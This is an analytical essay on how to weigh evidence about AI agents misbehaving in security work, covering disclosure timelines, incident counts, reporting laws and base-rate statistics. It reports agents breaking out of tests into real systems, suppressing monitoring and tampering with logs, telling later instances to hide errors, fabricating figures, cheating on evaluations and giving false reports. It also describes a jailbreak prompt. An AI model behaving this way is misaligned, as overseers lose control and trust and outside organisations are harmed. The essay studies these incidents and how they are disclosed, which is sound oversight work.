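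Anna Pham, founder of the malware research group Malbear Labs, had even better records, but of deliberate misuse. She found a server on which a Chinese-speaking attacker had been running an agent based on the model DeepSeek Flash. The server held transcripts of more than 70 sessions over two weeks and a 78,000-character prompt written to make the model ignore its safeguards. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* relays her interview with Metro, in which she says the agent never refused a request and was not rogue, because it did what its operator had set it up to do.

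Pham's case is therefore misuse, and she deserves credit for not presenting it as something more unusual. The agent treated the campaign as a game and had awarded itself 3,725 points by the time she found it. Claude gave false reports to the attackers using it in 2025, so an agent's own score is not proof of what it broke into. The attacked companies' logs would be better evidence.

Irregular, the firm whose test environment featured in the Claude breaches, deliberately tried to produce misbehaviour. In its *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, agents with standard tools and common kinds of prompt carried out attacks without being told to. They exploited flaws, disabled security defences and smuggled secrets past software meant to stop leaks. An experiment can rule out a hidden human operator as the source of the behaviour. But Irregular describes the models only as "public production LLMs", which covers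 many versions, and anyone repeating the work would need to know which one to use and how many runs to expect before something happened. The firm also sells security services for AI, so it benefits if customers worry about their agents.

### curl and the invented vulnerabilities

The best-known complaint about AI in security work comes from the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that a huge number of other products use. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written text. Only about 5% of all those reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

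The maintainers' accounts are strong evidence that AI tools can produce convincing nonsense about security, because the maintainers know their code better than almost anyone and had to work through the reports one by one. But the accounts are poor evidence of how a particular model behaves, since the maintainers receive a finished report and do not see the prompt. The report could look identical whether the model invented a flaw after an honest request to check the code or someone told it to write up a serious vulnerability even if none existed.

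In either case, the submitter deserves much of the blame for sending an unchecked claim. A bounty makes this tempting, because a report takes almost no effort to generate and one successful report can make up for many rejected ones. Ending the payments changed submitters' incentives to send reports to curl, but not the models.

Stenberg also described a much better experience with AI in the autumn of 2025. Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, used AI tools on curl and sent the project a long list of possible flaws, which led to about 50 fixes. This suggests that much depends on who is using the tools, but the models could still be at fault, since Rogers may have had better tools than the people sending slop. Stenberg's 5% also cannot serve as an error rate for AI, because it includes reports by people who worked without AI.

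### When to believe an anecdote

A useful anecdote should come with logs, an identifiable model, an independent witness and a result that someone else can repeat. Few accounts have all four. The table shows what some of the accounts above include and what they lack.

| Account | Logs | Model | Prompt and settings | Attempts | Independent witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Requests and messages | Known only from Trajectory Labs | Known only from Trajectory Labs | About 40 agents in the first event | Trajectory Labs |
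| Open-source maintainer and bystander | Public thread | Unknown to them; AISI identified it | Unknown to them | Unknown to them | AISI |
| German wiki | About 18,000 posts | OpenAI's, version unknown | Only what the agents wrote about their task | Unknown | OpenAI's acknowledgement |
| Malbear Labs | Transcripts of over 70 sessions | DeepSeek Flash | Prompt recovered | Over 70 sessions, one operator | The victims, but Pham has not named the main one |
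| curl | Submitted reports | Usually unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Several maintainers |

The evidence needed depends on the claim. Logs and a witness are enough to establish that an agent attacked the open-source project, and the maintainer did not need to know the model's name to report this correctly. Showing that a certain model tends to behave this way also requires the exact version, the prompt and the number of attempts.

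Reproducing the behaviour is the hardest part, because an agent may act differently each time it runs. If it does something in one run in a hundred, a sceptic who tries the same task ten times will miss it about 90% of the time, so the sceptic should not conclude that the practitioner made it up. A practitioner who ran the agent hundreds of times and posted the worst result should give the number of runs.

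### One statement, many entries

Readers can easily overcount witnesses, especially if they rely on incident databases. The AI Incident Database's entry on the PyPI package has 16 reports attached. Two are by Anthropic, 12 are news articles about Anthropic's announcement of 30 July, and two are articles about AI agents' break-ins more broadly. Nearly all of these reports rely on what Anthropic said about itself, so counting them as 16 confirmations would be a serious mistake.

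The editors also made three separate entries from the same announcement, one for each breach that Anthropic described. This is reasonable, since the breaches affected different organisations. But Anthropic had not said when this breach happened, so the editors used the date of the announcement. A chart of incidents by date could therefore show a misleading burst of activity on 30 July that reflects Anthropic's publishing schedule more than its agents' actions.

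The editors explain this in their notes. When Anthropic published its longer assessment in September, the editors prepared a single abridged record that they could link to all four Anthropic entries. The risk is that users will download the totals and ignore the notes.

The OECD monitor's machine-written entry on the same breaches requires more caution. Software also classified the event as an incident, based on what "the article explicitly states". The summary refers to AI systems "escaping test environments", although it also attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration. The Claude agents did not have to escape, because someone had left the connection open. A researcher who used the monitor to count escapes would wrongly include this case.

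News sites in several languages repeated the same account of the Epoch case. TecnoAndroid in Italian, AndreyEx in Russian, IT之家 in Chinese and GeekWeek in Polish all give the same figures of 36,411 requests and 487 messages. AndreyEx credits a BleepingComputer report of 16 November, which drew on what Epoch and Trajectory Labs had published. The four articles therefore rest on two witnesses, and on only one for the claim about which model was responsible.

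## Which cases become public, and who gains from publication

Even without duplicates, the record contains only the cases that somebody published. It may include most of the serious ones, since a serious attack has a victim who may complain, and a developer that hid one would be in worse trouble when it came out. But people may publish only when they have something to gain or are about to be found out, in which case the published cases may be a poor guide to what the agents did. The dates help here, because they show how long each party knew about a case before disclosing it and what happened just before the disclosure.

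### How long the cases took to appear

The table covers some of the better-documented cases of 2026, including a few new ones. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency case, in which a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a wallet that its testers had not given it. The dates for the UN data hub and for OpenAI's September sandbox escape come from press reports that the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. A dash means there is no reliable date.

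| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to affected party | First publication | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude breach | January | August | – | September | Anthropic's further search of its records |
| Three other Claude breaches | Earlier in 2026 | From 23 July | After discovery | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| UN trade data hub (OpenAI) | April to June | – | – | 26 September | Outside researchers' data |
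| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister raised it at the UN |
| Cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | – | Mid-October | OpenAI's new disclosure process |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face found it first | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | The victim's announcement |
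| AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | The maintainer met the agent as it worked | Later in 2026 | AISI's decision to report on itself |
| Sandbox escape (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | – | By 26 September | A pause in training |
| Epoch AI | From 20 October | 20 October | 21 October | By 16 November | Both organisations chose to publish |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | – | – | – | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
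| Meta | – | After the Hugging Face incident | – | August | A search prompted by that incident |
| Google | – | After the Hugging Face incident | – | By 25 September | A Wall Street Journal report |

In the slow cases, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach and another 29 to email the agency. The public learned of it 13 days later. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January breach and roughly another month to publish it. When delays were short, someone was usually monitoring at the time. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, although staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run.

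This makes it hard to draw conclusions from the dates of the incidents. By 16 October OpenAI had described 19 incidents on its disclosure page, and Forlini reports that most dated from May or June. Perhaps OpenAI's agents misbehaved most in those months, or perhaps OpenAI searched those months most thoroughly because they led up to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, which should reduce the number of incidents, but it has also extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should increase the number it finds.

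The notice column is the emptiest. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, most of which have not told the public what they learned. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on the internet, and said it could not notify those users. It strips names and contact details from user data before training on it, which protects privacy but makes the images' owners hard to trace. OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted the images, so the case's row in the table would be incomplete even if every other date were known.

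### How one disclosure led to the next

The disclosures began when Hugging Face announced the break-in, before anyone knew who was responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. These allegations have not yet been tested in court. OpenAI named itself as responsible on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its records two days later, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's admission of three breaches just over a week after OpenAI's admission.

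Google and Meta followed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, both companies say they found similar behaviour after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to look. In Meta's case, a model got out of a misconfigured sandbox and into another company's systems. Google confirmed its case after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so a competitor's incident seems to have prompted the search and a newspaper the confirmation. (This was not the attack on Epoch AI, which came later and involved a different tester.)

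Both cases arose in tests by Irregular, the firm whose environment also featured in the Claude breaches. One supplier's set-up mistakes may therefore have given all three developers' models the opportunity, which makes the similar reports weaker evidence that advanced models in general will leave their tests. Those mistakes would not fully explain why the models then attacked real systems, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that some models are much more inclined to do so than others.

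About 100 people were involved in some way in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and evidence of other incidents surfaced as they worked. Reuters reported that the company's lawyers discouraged investigators from extending the investigation to those incidents, but OpenAI denies this. Two people familiar with the investigation described it as locked down and shaped by lawyers.

Outsiders then found cases that OpenAI had not announced. In early September, Reuters and the people who discovered the agents' takeover of the German wiki made it public. MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed it. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports and a framework for publishing more. The following week Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, described agents that had bypassed an Australian health agency's anti-bot controls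 and probed US government websites. Transluce attributed the agents to OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that much of the activity in Transluce's report overlapped with cases it was already investigating. This may well be true, since OpenAI was reviewing an enormous number of logs. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was about to publish a case or would have kept it to itself, so whether they believe it would have published depends on how much they trust the company.

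Nearly everything in the table from before August therefore became public through a search that began when one victim, Hugging Face, noticed an attack. If Hugging Face had missed it, OpenAI might still have found it in its own logs, but Anthropic, Google and Meta would have had much less reason to search theirs. A developer may be missing from the table because its agents behaved well or because it didn't look. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to the companies that have reported incidents months late, but the list is still short given how many companies train agents.

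The victims are not a random sample either. According to OpenAI, some of the affected sites belong to governments, universities and public agencies because its research agents look for reputable sources of public information. These organisations answer to parliaments and have press offices. If an agent probed a small online shop's site, the owner would probably blame an ordinary bot.

### How many cases stayed unpublished

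Several much larger numbers are in circulation. They differ mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 | 25 September | OpenAI-related incidents made public by OpenAI, outside researchers or the Australian government |
| Roughly two dozen | Mid-September | Incidents OpenAI had found, by one person's estimate |
| 19 | 16 October | Incidents described on OpenAI's disclosure page |
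| More than 80 | November | Times OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing, by its own admission as California reports it |
| More than 100 | 26 September | Organisations OpenAI had notified |
| Tens of thousands | 26 September | Episodes of unexpected model behaviour under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers |

The first two figures come from Reuters. The difference between them, about nine, is not a reliable count of the cases OpenAI was withholding, because the public cases include some that outsiders found, which may not have been among OpenAI's two dozen. The estimate was also out of date by the time Reuters published it. Two people close to the company said the number kept rising as teams went through the logs.

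The figure of more than 80 incidents is the most informative about OpenAI's disclosures, because the company gave it to the California Attorney General's office during an investigation in which the office had issued subpoenas. It is about four times the number on the disclosure page a month earlier. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, describing the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could take to mean 80 attacks of that kind. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying the company had found no other incident as severe. Both statements can be true. The public would need a list of the incidents to judge how serious the others were, and California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide one in full. OpenAI denies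 stonewalling.

The figure of tens of thousands of incidents comes from Axios's *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, as summarised by Parekh. The incidents include attempts to bypass guardrails, escape sandboxes, hijack websites, set up message boards and get round monitors. Some took place in the real world and some in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A test in which someone pushed a model into attacking a dummy server is useful to the developer, but very different from the Medicare breach. Nobody can use the total to estimate how many outsiders were affected without knowing how many of the incidents came from red-teaming.

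An "episode" may also be much smaller than an "incident". About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent's run is an episode, that incident alone accounts for about 700 episodes, and 80 incidents of the same size would produce 56,000. Most incidents must have been far smaller, so this is not an estimate, but it shows that tens of thousands of episodes and a few dozen incidents could be much the same events. The episodes could equally well be many thousands of small cases that nobody has published.

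METR's incident list is narrower because it leaves out tests designed to draw out misbehaviour. Companies shared two of the listed incidents anonymously, which shows that developers know of some cases they have not publicly linked to themselves. The list doesn't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept private or failed to catch.

The sceptic is clearly right about the number of cases, since the published ones are a small minority by any of the larger counts. It is harder to judge how serious the unpublished cases are. The public record probably includes a good share of the large attacks on organisations able to detect them, but a much smaller share of unnoticed attacks and of false reports by agents.

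### What developers gain and lose

Critics accuse developers of exaggerating how dangerous their models are and of playing down what went wrong, and a single statement can do both. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that its models were "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several systems, and that many other companies' models soon would be too. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. These claims make the models sound formidable and the attack seem less like one company's failure.

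California argues in its complaint that OpenAI's statements, along with press coverage, evoked science fiction about "rogue" AI when the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Each account suits the side giving it, because a plaintiff needs an identifiable company that made avoidable mistakes, while a defendant does better if the problem is difficult and shared by the whole industry. OpenAI's own technical report supports much of California's version, since it describes the impossible tasks, the training that rewarded cheating and the alert of 27 June.

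A developer that plans to sell shares has a similar mixture of motives. Investors will pay more for a company whose model can do remarkable things, and less if the company has an unknown number of victims. Such a company would ideally disclose an incident in which the model showed great capability, the damage was limited, and the fault has been found. A long list of small, embarrassing incidents on government websites doesn't fit this description, but the Hugging Face disclosures come fairly close.

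Liability discourages publication, because anything a developer publishes can be cited in a lawsuit. Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The next month, Bonta cited this report against OpenAI, along with the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Myrow reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer at another company would notice that OpenAI's disclosures had given the state evidence.

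Secrecy did not work for OpenAI. In his complaint, Bonta treats the limited information the company provided as a further wrong, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive directly that emailing a general government inbox was unacceptable. Developers therefore have a good reason to publish early if they expect someone else to find the case, but much less reason if the only evidence is in their own logs.

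### What the other sources gain and lose

Independent evaluators depend on AI developers for access, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements that give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire what it calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its trained models. Goodfire will also publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

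Transluce's position has changed the most. In September it was finding OpenAI's agents on other people's websites and could publish without OpenAI's help. Two months later it could get much better evidence, but it also had something to lose by embarrassing OpenAI. The change is probably worth it, because website traces can't show how a model was trained or what it was told to do. But if Transluce publishes fewer embarrassing findings next year, readers won't know whether OpenAI's agents improved or Transluce became more cautious about what it publishes.

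Evaluators also have a reason to find something alarming. Their funding, staff and influence depend on people believing that AI systems need independent testing, and a report that finds nothing attracts little notice. This incentive opposes the pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies, but the two don't reliably cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while being gentle with the company that gives it access.

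A government body like AISI depends less on any one developer's goodwill, though it still needs early access to models. When its own test went wrong, AISI, like any institution, had a reason to stress how quickly it stopped the runs. It also had a reason to disclose the incident, because it could hardly ask companies to report theirs while concealing its own.

Security vendors gain customers when people are afraid, and the 80% ransomware figure shows how inaccurate claims can be when nobody checks the method. But vendors also have a reputation to protect among professionals, who can check technical claims against their own logs and enjoy proving a rival wrong. Vendors therefore have a much stronger incentive to be accurate in a list of file fingerprints than in a general statement about AI. Irregular has an additional conflict of interest because it tests models for the companies whose agents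 caused the trouble. It has reason not to blame them, and to prefer a configuration mistake as the explanation, since that is easier to fix than a model. However, its explanation of "human error" in its own tests is more credible because it is unflattering to a firm that sells security.

Practitioners may gain attention, work or a conference talk from a dramatic case. An anecdote in which the agent did roughly what it was asked won't be shared widely. But coming forward can also hurt practitioners. The researcher whose agent took customer records from WorkOS had to tell the company that they were behind an intrusion, and Trajectory Labs had to admit that it had tested agents on Epoch's website without consent.

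Victims' incentives to publicise a case depend on who speaks for them. The security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to say nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. Less than a week later, Australia's prime minister discussed it with reporters in New York. The agency had a security failure to explain, while a politician could present the breach as something a foreign company had done to Australia.

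Employees often have the earliest information and risk the most by disclosing it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect staff from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct. Several of the most useful details in the Reuters reports came from unnamed sources. Such sources may have grievances and may know only part of the story, but without them the public would know little about how lawyers influenced the investigation.

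### Were the disclosures publicity stunts?

The strong version of the claim is that companies staged or exaggerated the incidents to advertise their models. The dates fit this claim poorly, because a company that wanted publicity would choose when to disclose. OpenAI spoke about the Hugging Face incident five days after the victim did, Google confirmed its case after a newspaper had the story, and the public learned about the Medicare portal from a foreign prime minister. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 22 September, but that week's disclosures about OpenAI included Albanese's and Transluce's, whose timing OpenAI did not control.

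The content is a better test. Some incidents make a model look impressive, such as a coordinated attack through unknown software flaws. Others only make it look untrustworthy. In one of the six cases that OpenAI published in September, described in IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into its task summaries telling later instances of itself to hide errors or invent missing information. In another, an unreleased model that couldn't get the figures it needed made them up and presented them as real. Neither case would help to advertise a model, and uploading customers' images to a public website doesn't show much skill.

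OpenAI has also suffered setbacks. It stopped training its most capable models for the second time since July, and California is asking a court to make it change how it works and give up profits from the disputed practices. These setbacks are good evidence that the disclosures hurt the company, but weaker evidence about its motives, because OpenAI may not have expected them. Disclosure may also have seemed less damaging than silence if OpenAI thought outsiders would soon find the same cases.

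The disclosures that count most against the stunt theory are therefore the ones no outsider could have made. OpenAI revealed that its staff saw the message-board alert two weeks before the attack and let the run continue, and Anthropic revealed that it had removed training tasks that might have made Mythos 5 less likely to break out. Both disclosures make the company look careless without making its model look more powerful.

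A weaker version of the claim still holds, because companies can describe real incidents in flattering terms. OpenAI's references to unprecedented events and state-of-the-art capabilities are hard to read as neutral, though readers can discount that wording and still believe the logs.

### Rules that could change the incentives

OpenAI's framework of 16 September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, is the most detailed voluntary scheme. It covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties, have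 no fixed timetable.

The targets improve on OpenAI's earlier disclosure, which the company described as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It published one incident from 6 October on its website within ten days. But the targets can't shorten the months before anyone notices a case, and the Medicare breach would presumably have had no deadline, because it had an outside victim. OpenAI therefore has the most freedom to delay publishing the cases that the public most needs to hear about quickly. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

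Legal duties are harder to ignore but narrower than many people assume. The EU's AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these by their results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
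- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An internal test that harms nobody falls outside this definition.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so on the public evidence, most of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control would not have been reportable on that ground.

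One part of the California definition can cover a harmless test. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to produce it. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to tamper with their logs might qualify, because the benchmark was designed to measure hacking skill. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has risen enough, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't.

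New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers. Its 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but amendments brought the two laws close together, so it will probably treat a harmless test in much the same way. None of the three laws requires publication.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can also reward the company for not looking. Suppose two developers' agents behave equally badly, but only one developer searches its old logs. That developer then has incidents to report and may face a lawsuit, while the other can truthfully say it knows of none. Requiring developers to search their logs at fixed intervals and state what they searched would remove some of this advantage. This would be expensive, since OpenAI expects its own review to take months, but the companies concerned already use software to read most of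 their transcripts.

The US has no equivalent federal duty. The government task force's talks in November 2026 about legal protection for infrastructure providers are not binding. They concern organisations that suffer attacks, so they would not affect contained tests inside a developer. But they could help with cases that developers miss, if a power company becomes more willing to share its logs. Reuters also reports that some legislators want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Such audits might uncover incidents that no victim noticed.

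For now, the public may learn more from the California lawsuit than from any of these rules. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could give the public its first substantial set of internal records that the developer did not select. If OpenAI settles before trial, most of those records may never become public.

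## How often it happens: the missing base rates

Even if the California case forced OpenAI to hand over a complete list of incidents, the list would not show how often its agents misbehave. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 0.8% if there were 10,000 runs, which would be worrying for an agent trusted with passwords, but only one in 12.5 million if there were a billion. OpenAI has described reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs, so the lower rate may be closer to the truth. But many of those runs presumably gave the agent no route to anyone else's systems, so they are not evidence of how it would behave if it had one.

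A base rate is the number of runs in which a behaviour occurred, divided by the number in which it could have occurred. The public often learns the first number for security agents but hardly ever the second. Anthropic and AISI have come closest to publishing both.

### Six runs in 141,006, and ten in 122

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI found out-of-scope actions against real people or organisations in 10 of its 122 runs, or about one in 12.

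AISI's figures also allow a rough comparison between models. AISI did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's actions all came from one run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. That means 21% of Mythos 5's runs were affected, compared with 3% of Sol's.

Both samples are small, so each rate needs an interval, meaning the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The simplest formula breaks down when there are very few cases (for Sol it gives a lower limit below zero). Wilson's method copes better. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

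(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The proportion for Mythos 5 is 9 out of 43, or 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. For Sol, it is 1 out of 35, or 3%, with an interval of 0.5% to 15%.

| Model | Affected runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |
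| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5–14% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is probably real, even though their intervals overlap slightly. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, so their average rate is unlikely to be much above 8%. At a true rate of 8%, 44 clean runs in a row would happen about one time in forty (0.92^44 ≈ 0.025). The evidence for any single model is far weaker, because each had only about nine runs. A model as prone to incidents as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without one, so this result is not a good reason to choose any of the five.

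All these calculations assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent. Some AISI agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one bad run may have made others more likely. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same evaluation, with the same real company within reach. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals show. The comparison between Mythos 5 and Sol also assumes that AISI's faulty prompts affected both models about equally.

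### Why the two rates can't be compared

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that AISI was reckless or that Anthropic's agents hardly ever misbehave.

The biggest difference is internet access. AISI deliberately switched it on for the whole exercise. In most of Anthropic's security evaluations the environment is not supposed to be connected, and Anthropic's July post does not report how many of the 141,006 runs had a working connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be 0.6%. If only 100 did, it would be 6%, which is inside the interval for AISI's runs. The whole difference between the two rates could therefore come from runs in which Claude had no way to reach a third party.

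The tasks differed too. AISI used one hard challenge on two cyber ranges, and some of its agents wrongly believed they could not solve it within the rules. Anthropic's evaluations included a mix of tasks, and its known breaches happened when something went wrong with the task, such as a target that shut down partway through. Easy exercises give an agent little reason to look elsewhere, so including many of them can lower the overall breach rate.

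According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, so in that respect they were stricter than Anthropic's. A Claude agent that believed its prompt, which said it was offline, also had some reason to think everything it reached was part of the exercise.

The affected runs in both cases went ahead without cyber classifiers, so the safeguards differed less than one might expect. The cases differed in containment because Anthropic meant to seal its agents in and AISI did not.

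Finally, Anthropic and AISI counted different events. Anthropic counted six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. AISI counted any out-of-scope action aimed at real people or organisations, whether or not it succeeded. By Anthropic's standard, the agent that spent days trying to slip malicious code past a maintainer might not count, because the maintainer refused the code. That standard can also exclude extensive misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models. One of them scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets before breaking into one company, and Anthropic would not have counted that run if the break-in had failed.

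Both counts also treat each run as one unit, so an exercise that ends in ten minutes counts as much as one that goes on for many hours. Anthropic's seven known bad runs, including the one it found later, each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

A different set of figures from AISI shows how much depends on the definition. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, cheating is any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that takes a shortcut to the goal. Every model that AISI tested attempted it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were:

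| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Sol's rate is 12.6% in one AISI exercise and 3% in another. Some of the gap may be chance, since the 3% is one run in 35 and its interval reaches 15%. But the exercises also counted different behaviour, as looking up a solution online is cheating rather than an attack on anyone. The ranking of the OpenAI models is also uncertain, because even with 475 runs the interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, which includes Sol's 12.6%.

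The cheating rates also give minor and serious cases the same weight. In one misconfigured task that was impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This case counts the same in the percentage as a model searching for the answer. AISI described it four days before its agents began attacking the open-source project, so a reader interested in what might happen next would have learned more from that description than from the table.

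### Cases that nobody found

So far these calculations have assumed that the searchers found every case. Anthropic certainly didn't the first time.

Anthropic's July review relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed the transcripts containing the January breach. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and the discovery raised the total to four incidents in seven runs. Dividing seven by 141,006 would not give a correct rate, because the new case came from outside the original set and Anthropic does not say how many transcripts it had overlooked.

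Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to security, training environments, and the logs of subagents (agents started by other agents). It scanned these for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

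This is a serious effort and good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens of obvious break-ins, but it is useless as a base rate. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is one in 69 million, about 2,900 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because Anthropic added an enormous number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because agents behaved better. One run can also leave several transcripts if the agent uses subagents, so the denominator is no longer a number of runs.

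To estimate how often AI misbehaviour happens in security work, it helps to know how many cases a search would miss. If the search catches a known share of true cases and raises no false alarms, the estimated total is the number found divided by that share.

| Search | Found | Estimated total if it catches 100% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first, 141,006 runs | 6 | 6 (0.0043%) | 7.5 (0.0053%) | 12 (0.0085%) |
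| Anthropic's second, 481 million transcripts | 7 | 7 | 8.75 | 14 |
| AISI's incident review, 122 runs | 10 | 10 (8.2%) | 12.5 (10.2%) | 20 (16.4%) |
| AISI's cheating monitor, GPT-5.4, 475 runs | 67 | 67 (14.1%) | 84 (17.6%) | 134 (28.2%) |

Anthropic's descriptions of its two searches include no catch rate. AISI estimated how often its cheating monitor misses a case, using examples that people had identified by hand, but in its post it left out the estimate and said only that the published rates are lower bounds. AISI reviewed the 122 runs with a mix of software and expert reading, which is more feasible for a set of that size, but its summary also includes no catch rate.

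The second search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which gives a rough check on how many cases it misses. A search that caught only half of true cases would find all four about 6% of the time, so a catch rate well below 50% looks unlikely. But this reasoning assumes that the known incidents are typical. They may be easier to spot than the rest, since Anthropic had already found them by other means, and anyone designing a new search would make sure it caught them.

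Finding no further cases does not rule them out, and how many could remain depends on the share of incidents the search catches. If it catches 80% of severe incidents, it would miss two further ones only 4% of the time. At 50%, it would miss four about 6% of the time. At 10%, it could plausibly have missed more than two dozen. These figures assume that each miss is independent, which is optimistic when the same model reads every transcript. If Claude tends to accept another Claude's claim that its surroundings are simulated, it will do so repeatedly.

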